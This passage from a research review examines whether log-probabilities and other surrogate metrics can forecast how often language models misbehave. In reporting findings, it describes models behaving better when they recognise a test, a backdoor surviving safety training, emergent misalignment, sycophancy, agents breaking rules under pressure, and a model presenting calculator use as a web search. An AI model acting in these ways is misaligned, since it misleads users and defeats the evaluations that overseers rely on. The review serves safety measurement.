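| The keyword anywhere in a sampled response | many full responses | expensive |

Jones and colleagues describe the third as closer to what they wanted to measure. They show what the first misses with two sentences that name the same ingredients in opposite order. Both are correct instructions, but the exact-sentence measure counts only one.

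The third proxy still depends on particular words. The keyword may appear in a warning never to mix two products or in a refusal that explains the danger, yet be missing from instructions that use a brand name or a chemical formula. If post-training teaches a model to explain its refusals, the keyword could appear more often while useful instructions become rarer.

The forecasts worked reasonably well with both low-compute and high-compute proxies, but this does not mean that one proxy can replace another. Jones and colleagues tested the low-compute proxies and the sampled one on different models. The results suggest that the riskiest values of each proxy follow a similar trend as the number of queries grows. They do not provide a link function from the probability of the exact sentence to the rate of useful instructions, which a developer would need if they had only enough compute to measure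 the probability.

### First tokens and written answers

The most direct evidence of a gap between probabilities and behaviour comes from multiple-choice tests. A common shortcut is to treat the option letter with the highest probability at the first position of the response as the model's answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared this letter with what six instruction-tuned models wrote in response to MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues. They trained a classifier, 99% accurate in their tests, to identify the option chosen in each written survey answer.

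On the survey questions, the two methods disagreed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the 70-billion one. Many disagreements were refusals. The smaller model declined about half of the survey questions under some instructions, and it refused every question in the MMLU section on moral scenarios. Its first-token probabilities still yielded an answer to those questions, so this method recorded opinions and knowledge that users would never have seen. Other disagreements occurred when a response began with a phrase such as "Sure", which left only the remaining probability at that position for the option letters.

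The prompt could also shift the first-token probabilities, and the written answers only partly shifted with them. When the prompt included a sample question whose answer was C, the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time. When the prompt told the model to start its answer with a single letter and gave no sample question, the figure was 32.1%. With the sample question, the written answers were spread more evenly over the options than the first-token choices were.

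The MMLU results show how the gap can distort a trend across model sizes.

| Llama 2 chat model | Disagreement | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| 13 billion | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| 70 billion | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |

Accuracy rose by 19.0 points on the first measure and 14.6 on the second between the smallest model and the largest. About a quarter of the apparent improvement on the first measure therefore came from the two methods converging, probably because larger models were better at starting with a letter as instructed. Although the first-token scores had no sampling noise, a curve fitted to them would be too steep, and extrapolating from it would overestimate further improvement.

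The two methods can produce similar averages and still disagree on individual questions. Mixtral, another of the models, had an accuracy of 65.9% by first token and 66.3% by written answer, yet the two methods gave different answers on 9% of the questions. Matching averages are therefore not enough to establish which requests a model will comply with.

These models are old, and the study tested only the first token. Wang and colleagues left open whether scoring complete answers would do better, and called for comparing those scores with written text too. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more robust than first-token choices when the questions were altered, except in the one model whose first-token choices matched its written answers, where both methods were similarly robust.

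Even a model's written answer about its behaviour may not match what it does. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks and classified their habits on 23 scales, such as when they asked the user questions. When the researchers asked models how they typically behave, the replies matched their most common observed behaviour on only about half of the scales. The models had no obvious reason to give misleading answers about such ordinary working habits.

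### What fixed strings measure well

There is also good evidence for log-probabilities, mostly from studies of what models know. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways to test whether a model has learned a rule of English. The direct way is to give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The indirect way is to ask the model which word is most likely to come next, which also requires it to understand the question and report the result.

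Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on predicting words, judging which of two words fits a sentence, and recognising grammatical sentences. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The further a question moved from plain word prediction, the less its results correlated with the direct measure. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about language does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They compared this with the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion.

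Their experiments covered a small set of older models and gave no worked examples in the prompts, but Kauf and colleagues later got consistent results with 7-billion-parameter models. In pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models gave the sensible sentence a higher log-probability 93% to 97% of the time, before and after instruction tuning. When both sentences were possible but one was unlikely, as in the pair about the nanny and the boy, they gave the likelier sentence a higher log-probability 71% to 82% of the time.

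These successes are compatible with the failures of first-token scoring because the two kinds of study differ in two ways. The successful studies use well-matched pairs, which cancel most effects of style and length. They also compare the model's scores with human judgements of grammar or plausibility, whereas the first-token studies compare them with what the model writes in response to a request.

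The choice of safety measure therefore depends on the question. If a model refuses every request about a dangerous procedure, a high log-probability for the correct next step suggests that the knowledge is still there, which matters if someone can fine-tune the model or get round its refusals. The same log-probability is weak evidence about how often the model will output that step for an ordinary user.

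### A margin that moved without the judge noticing

The case for log-probabilities is harder to assess when the aim is to measure a disposition. In the experiment described earlier, the first training step moved Nadaf's margin further when the models were trained on insecure code than when they were trained on the same code presented as teaching material, but this difference did not appear in a judge's verdicts on the models' free answers.

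Nadaf gave this as one reason for preferring the margin, but it is a weak one. A measure that shows the expected difference is better only if that difference exists in the model's behaviour, and the judge was the only measure in this comparison based on behaviour.

Too little sampling could explain why the judge found no clear difference. Each fine-tuned model gave 400 answers, of which roughly 7 to 21 were misaligned for insecure code and 18 to 32 for the teaching version. If the true rates were 6% and 4%, a reliable comparison would take about 1,900 independent answers per model, and these answers came from only eight questions. More samples might reveal the expected order, though the existing results show no sign of it.

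The margin also has problems. The first-step difference was consistent across prompts but small, at about 7% of the movement that both kinds of code produced. Ordinary harmless chat pushed the margin towards misaligned answers more directly than insecure code did, and insecure code with its link to the prompts broken pushed it more directly still. The complete weight changes of three published models that are broadly misaligned pushed it less than a single step on harmless chat did. So across different kinds of training data, the size of the push did not indicate how much misalignment would follow.

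The first step did predict how far the margin itself would move over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 across groups of prompts. But the margin rose on average after both kinds of training, and the prediction mostly reflected how easily each prompt's margin moved. A surrogate can predict its own later changes well without predicting what a model will write.

The result can also depend on whether the measure includes the aligned answers. In another experiment, Nadaf trained a model on bad data from four subjects together and compared it with a model made by adding up the changes from four separate training runs, one per subject. The average log-probability of the misaligned answers was 12.6 higher in the jointly trained model, which suggested more misalignment. But the full margin, which subtracts the log-probability of the aligned answers, was 9.2 lower because the aligned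 answers had gained even more. Nadaf had chosen the first measure in advance and could not explain why the aligned answers became more probable.

The judge was more useful when effects were large. In a separate experiment with stronger misalignment, blocking a set of internal directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. All these results come from one model, one fine-tuning method and one independent researcher, so the disagreement over insecure code shows that a margin and a judge can give different results, but not how often.

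### Counting more of the wordings

A developer can reduce the gap by scoring several wordings instead of one. In the example at the start, the combined probability of the chosen wording and the numbered list rises from 3.5% in the older model to 6.0% in the newer one. The change is now in the right direction, but it is still well short of the true fourfold rise because the set leaves out the friendly opening.

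The result depends on how the developer combines the scores. The mean log-probability of those two wordings falls from −4.15 to −4.87, because the tenfold drop in one outweighs the rise in the other. Adding the probabilities instead gives the chance that the model writes any one of the responses in the set. If every response in the set is an instance of the behaviour, this sum can't exceed the probability of the behaviour. Each response must include its ending, because otherwise one may be the beginning of another, and the sum would count some responses twice.

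*Measuring the Machine* (2026) presents a benchmark that compares models with human answers to a survey of values. It scores a fixed set of answers to each question, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and averages the shares over paraphrases. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one wording. But the shares cover only the listed answers, so they would not show that a model had begun to refuse the question or answer it in some other way.

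Any fixed set of paraphrases also goes out of date, because wordings collected from an older model will cover less of what a newer one writes. *w* will then fall again, though perhaps more slowly. Developers can collect fresh wordings from each model, but only from samples in which the model shows the behaviour.

Making a model choose from a list avoids some of this work, since the model has fewer ways to phrase its answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options greatly increased their total probability. However, it also lowered the accuracy of some pretrained models, including OPT 30B, so the format changed the performance being measured. In the study of Llama 2 and Mistral models, first-token choices and written answers still disagreed when the prompt instructed the model to start with a letter. Behaviour in a restricted format is also weak evidence of how a model will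 respond to open-ended requests, where most of the danger lies.

### Grouping by meaning and checking every model

The most faithful method is to sample full responses and have a judge group them by meaning, as in the estimates of elicitation probability described earlier. This counts wordings nobody anticipated but, like those estimates, it takes a lot of compute and is subject to judge errors.

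If a task has only a few possible responses, developers can add up the probabilities of those that mean the same thing, without sampling. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a medical assistant that can recommend "urgent review" or "immediate escalation", which are equivalent. The two phrases might have probabilities of 45% and 15% with one prompt, and 20% and 40% with a reworded prompt. The most probable phrase changes, but the combined probability of an urgent recommendation stays at 60%. Dixon recommends fixing the groups in advance, keeping a separate category for responses that fit none of them, and then calibrating the grouped probabilities on cases with known answers. In experiments with two models, the calibrated results were mostly stable when the prompt was reworded, though the order of the evidence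 still affected them.

The category for unmatched responses would be especially useful in a safety test. If it grew from 5% to 40% between two models, the developer would know that the old groups no longer described how the newer model responds. If the test tracked only the listed phrases, the same change might look like a fall in risk.

To calibrate a safety surrogate, a developer compares it with judged samples from each model in the series. In the opening example, judging 400 responses from each model would give estimated compliance rates of about 5% and 20%, with relative errors of roughly 22% and 10%. Dividing the probability of the chosen wording by these rates gives *w*, and the developer would see that it had fallen sharply. The developer has to repeat the comparison whenever post-training changes, because a new recipe can alter a model's style even when its size stays the same.

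This check needs few samples when a behaviour is common enough to measure without a surrogate, but for rare behaviours it needs the many samples that the surrogate was meant to avoid. A developer can check *w* on models or queries where compliance is common and assume that the result holds elsewhere, but safety training may change the wording of the few harmful responses that remain. Judged samples from a less safe variant of the target model have the same weakness, unless the developer corrects for how often the target model would write each response.

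## When a smooth curve can be trusted to forecast a discrete behaviour

Judged samples can show whether a surrogate matches behaviour in existing models. To learn whether it can forecast behaviour in future models, researchers have to compare earlier forecasts with what the later models did.

### How to test a forecast

A developer with five models of increasing size can run such a test by treating the largest as unknown:

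1. Choose the surrogate, the link function, the queries, the sampling settings and the judge, and publish them with the code.
2. Fit the curves to the four smaller models.
3. Publish a range for the fifth model's rate, such as 1 to 4 failures in 100,000 queries.
4. Sample responses from the fifth model, have the judge score them, and see whether the rate falls in the range.
5. Compare the forecast's error with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that the fifth model will have the same rate as the fourth.

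The simple rule matters because many rates change little from one model to the next, so even a useless surrogate can look accurate. Canale also recommends limiting how many harmless requests the model may refuse, since a model that refuses everything would pass any test of compliance. One success is weak evidence, so the developer has to repeat the test on several behaviours and series of models.

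### Why correlation is not enough

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test, in place of an outcome that takes years to observe, such as death. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice on patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. More patients died on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, than on a placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial in 1989. Irregular beats predicted death and the drugs reduced them, but the drugs also killed patients in some other way.

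The statistician Ross Prentice's 1989 criterion rules out such cases by requiring the outcome to be independent of the treatment once the surrogate is known (*Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, 2025). The surrogate in CAST failed this test, because patients whose irregular heartbeats were equally well suppressed had different risks of death depending on whether they kept taking the drug. For a language model, the treatment is whatever produced the new version, such as more compute, other data or a different post-training recipe. To meet the criterion, two models with the same surrogate value must have the same rate of the target behaviour, however their developers made them.

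A strong correlation within one study cannot establish that a smooth curve will forecast a discrete behaviour. Medical statisticians also look across many trials to see whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this test, called trial-level surrogacy, to language models. Each comparison of two versions counts as one data point, however many responses the judge has scored. Even with such methods, surrogates have often disappointed in medicine. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many drugs that won early US approval on surrogate evidence did not reach full approval after trials that measured clinical outcomes.

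### Forecasts of safety behaviour so far

Even for tests of ability, Lourie and colleagues found a predictable relation between scores and loss in only 18 of 46 cases. Forecasts of safety behaviour are much rarer, and none of the forecasts below meets every condition of the design above.

The closest example is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and counted how often each kind occurred. They fixed the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes.

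This replay measures the target behaviour directly, but the team also tested a surrogate, the share of unsafe answers on OpenAI's set of difficult prompts. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, they fitted a link function to three earlier models:

log(rate in ChatGPT) = α × log(share of unsafe answers on the test) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's test score into the formula. The table gives some of the results, in failures per 100,000 replies.

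| Category | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | Link-function forecast | Rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |

The link function's predictions were within a factor of about two in seven of its nine categories. They were about 16 times too low for non-violent wrongdoing and more than 30 times too low for extremism. The extremism test had saturated, with all four models scoring 0% unsafe, while the rate in ChatGPT rose from 0.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The fit also estimated two constants from only three earlier models.

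The replay was usually closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the replay's median error across several releases was a factor of 1.5. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. That forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live service, and estimate that without those differences no error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5.

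The replay did better than the simple rule, which assumes that GPT-5.2's rates will continue, in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer does not know in advance which those will be.

After seeing the outcomes, the team also found a mistake in the link-function forecasts. Once it was corrected, the replay beat the link function in six of nine categories rather than eight, so the published plan should also include tested code for the comparison methods. All these forecasts concern successive releases, so they do not isolate the effect of model scale.

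*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) uses the gap between two models' exam scores to predict how often one can get the other to comply with harmful requests. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for stronger Google and OpenAI models that were not used in the fit. However, Qwen2.5's curve was the best of several, and a forecaster could not have known beforehand which family to use.

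Two other studies tested their predictions on larger models that were left out of the fit. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) predicted the error rate of probes, small classifiers that monitor a model by reading its internal activations. Fits to the smallest models in a family predicted the probe error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. These predictions are useful for designing monitors, but they don't forecast how often the model will misbehave.

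Canale predicted how much training a model would need to meet a safety target. For the spam classifiers, a fit without the largest model predicted a range that contained the amount of training that model actually needed. For sycophancy, a fit without the 72-billion-parameter model predicted too little training for the one planned run, but two runs added later with different random seeds fell inside the predicted range.

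The clearest failed forecast concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) measured how well a probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The paper left out the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous, and reported a power law that would allow forecasts for larger models.

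Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used a similar probe on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Qwen 2.5 scored 0.71 at half a billion parameters, 0.79 at 3 billion, 0.69 at 7 billion and 0.73 at 32 billion. Gemma 2 fell from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. With 400 test prompts, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain these changes. None of these models was used to fit the original power law, so the original measurements may be sound even though the law does not extend to other families. The probe scores also predicted the models' answers poorly. The two Qwen models with the highest probe scores did no better than guessing when asked directly whether a prompt was a test.

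### How the link changes with scale

Developers usually change much more than model size between generations, and several of these changes can alter how a surrogate metric relates to the target behaviour.

Post-training can lower the visible rate of a behaviour without removing the underlying tendency. Panfilov and colleagues undid the safety training of 22 open models with a little further training, and the models kept their general abilities. The strength of safety training also varies between otherwise similar models. *aiXamine* (2026) found that models with the same base but different post-training often differed more in safety than models from unrelated developers. In Panfilov and colleagues' data, four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, but later Llama models returned to the general trend. A forecast fitted to the early models would have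 made the later ones look much safer than they were.

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from evaluations. It labelled 99% to 100% of those from standard tests as evaluations, and 5.4% of those from real use. Recognition affects a forecast only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on harmful requests. Telling the models a grader would assess the answer cut average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. But telling them the situation was real cut it to 12.2%, so they may have been reacting to any mention of consequences.

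If models behave differently when they recognise a test, improving recognition can produce a false trend. Suppose every model in a series complies with 1 in 1,000 queries it takes to be real and 1 in 100,000 it recognises as tests. If the smallest model recognises 20% of test queries and the largest 90%, the measured compliance rate falls more than sevenfold, although behaviour in real use has not changed. Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved recognition by at least about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters, so a new post-training recipe could create such a trend even among models of equal size.

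A smooth curve can miss behaviour tied to a rare trigger. At most model sizes, Canale's planted backdoor survived safety training that left out its trigger. Log-probabilities would not have helped a tester who did not know the trigger, because they depend on the text in the prompt. If a trigger appears in one query in a million and always causes a failure, the true failure rate is at least one in a million. A curve drawn from ordinary prompts could be exactly right about those prompts and still miss these failures.

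A surrogate also becomes less reliable once developers train against it. Suppose the surrogate is the log-probability of one fixed answer, which makes up 20% of a model's compliant responses. If training removes only that answer, its log-probability can fall without limit, but compliance falls by at most a fifth. There is little direct evidence of this problem in safety forecasting, but the risk is a reason to follow Schwarzer and Niekum's advice and check the model with measures not used in training.

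Canale's sycophancy experiment shows how hard such a check can be. The target was agreement with the user on at most 55% of questions, which a model could meet by contradicting the user. Agreement was at least 47% in every run, so no model contradicted the user constantly, but a model could still have followed the user on some questions and opposed the user on others. Canale could have tested for this by asking the trained models the same questions with no stated view, or with the opposite one, but did not.

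### The cost of a wrong slope

Even with a stable link, an error in a curve's slope can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose a model fails once in 10 million queries, so the base-10 logarithm of its failure probability *p* is −7. If log₁₀ *p* rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in compute, three such increases multiply *p* by 10^1.5, or about 32. If it rises by 1.0, they multiply *p* by 1,000.

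| Rise in log₁₀ *p* per tenfold compute | Failures in 10 million queries after one increase | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 32 | 178 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Canale gives a formula for the uncertainty in the slope of a fitted line. For five models spread evenly over a hundredfold range of compute, the 95% interval is the fitted slope plus or minus about twice the standard deviation of log₁₀ *p* around the line. If that standard deviation is 0.25, the rates typically differ from the line by a factor of 1.8, and the slope is uncertain by 0.5 in either direction. For a fitted slope of 0.5, the interval then runs from 0 to 1.0, and the forecast for the third increase runs from 1 failure to 1,000.

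Narrowing the uncertainty to 0.1 would require measuring each rate to within about 12%. That takes roughly 75 observed failures per model, or 750 million plain samples when the rate is one in 10 million. Different training runs of the same size would also have to vary very little. Canale proved that when a mixture of failures grows at different speeds, a line fitted to small models comes out too low for larger ones, and more measurement would not remove this bias.

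### Ranking, warning and certifying

A surrogate can be too inaccurate to forecast a rate and still help with a less demanding decision.

To choose between interventions, a developer needs the surrogate only to rank them correctly. If the developer compares two safety data sets on the same base model, an error that affects both versions equally cancels out. Current methods still often get the ranking wrong. When Williams and colleagues repeated their replay with WildChat, the public collection of conversations, the estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, and the replay picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wu and Wei's laws correctly identified whether more labels or a larger model was the cheaper way to improve a probe in 73% of cases. A wrong ranking wastes effort, but tests of the finished model can still catch the mistake.

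A warning that a risk is rising depends on the trend continuing in the same direction beyond the models measured. Across three OpenAI releases, there were 13 large changes in disallowed content. The replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, while scores on the difficult prompts did so for 7. Only four of the 13 came from the GPT-5.4 forecasts made without knowledge of the outcomes, and the replay was right on all four.

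Trends with model size are less dependable because they can differ between families. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether agents broke rules under pressure to meet performance targets. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, 12.5% of cases went from safe at 20 billion parameters to unsafe at 120 billion. In a similar comparison of two Qwen models, 16.2% went from unsafe to safe and only 1.2% the other way. A developer can still respond to a rising curve by testing that behaviour more heavily, since a false alarm leads only to extra tests, but a flat or falling curve is a weak reason to test less.

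Certifying that a rate will stay below a limit requires far more, because the whole plausible range has to fall below that limit. Suppose the limit is one failure in 100,000 queries, or 100 in 10 million. The forecast of 32 failures is within it, but if the slope could be as high as 1.0, the upper end of the range is ten times the limit. The developer also has to show that the link will hold for the new model and that the test covers the queries and triggers that will occur in use.

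A developer can rarely check such a certificate before release. Confirming a limit of one in 10 million takes about 30 million independent queries without a failure, and OpenAI does not expect its replay to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A safety margin based on past errors would have to be wide. To certify a rate below one in 100,000 while allowing for an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, a developer would need a forecast below about one in 2 million. That margin is based on the worst of only 20 forecasts for a single model, and the error could be larger for the next model.
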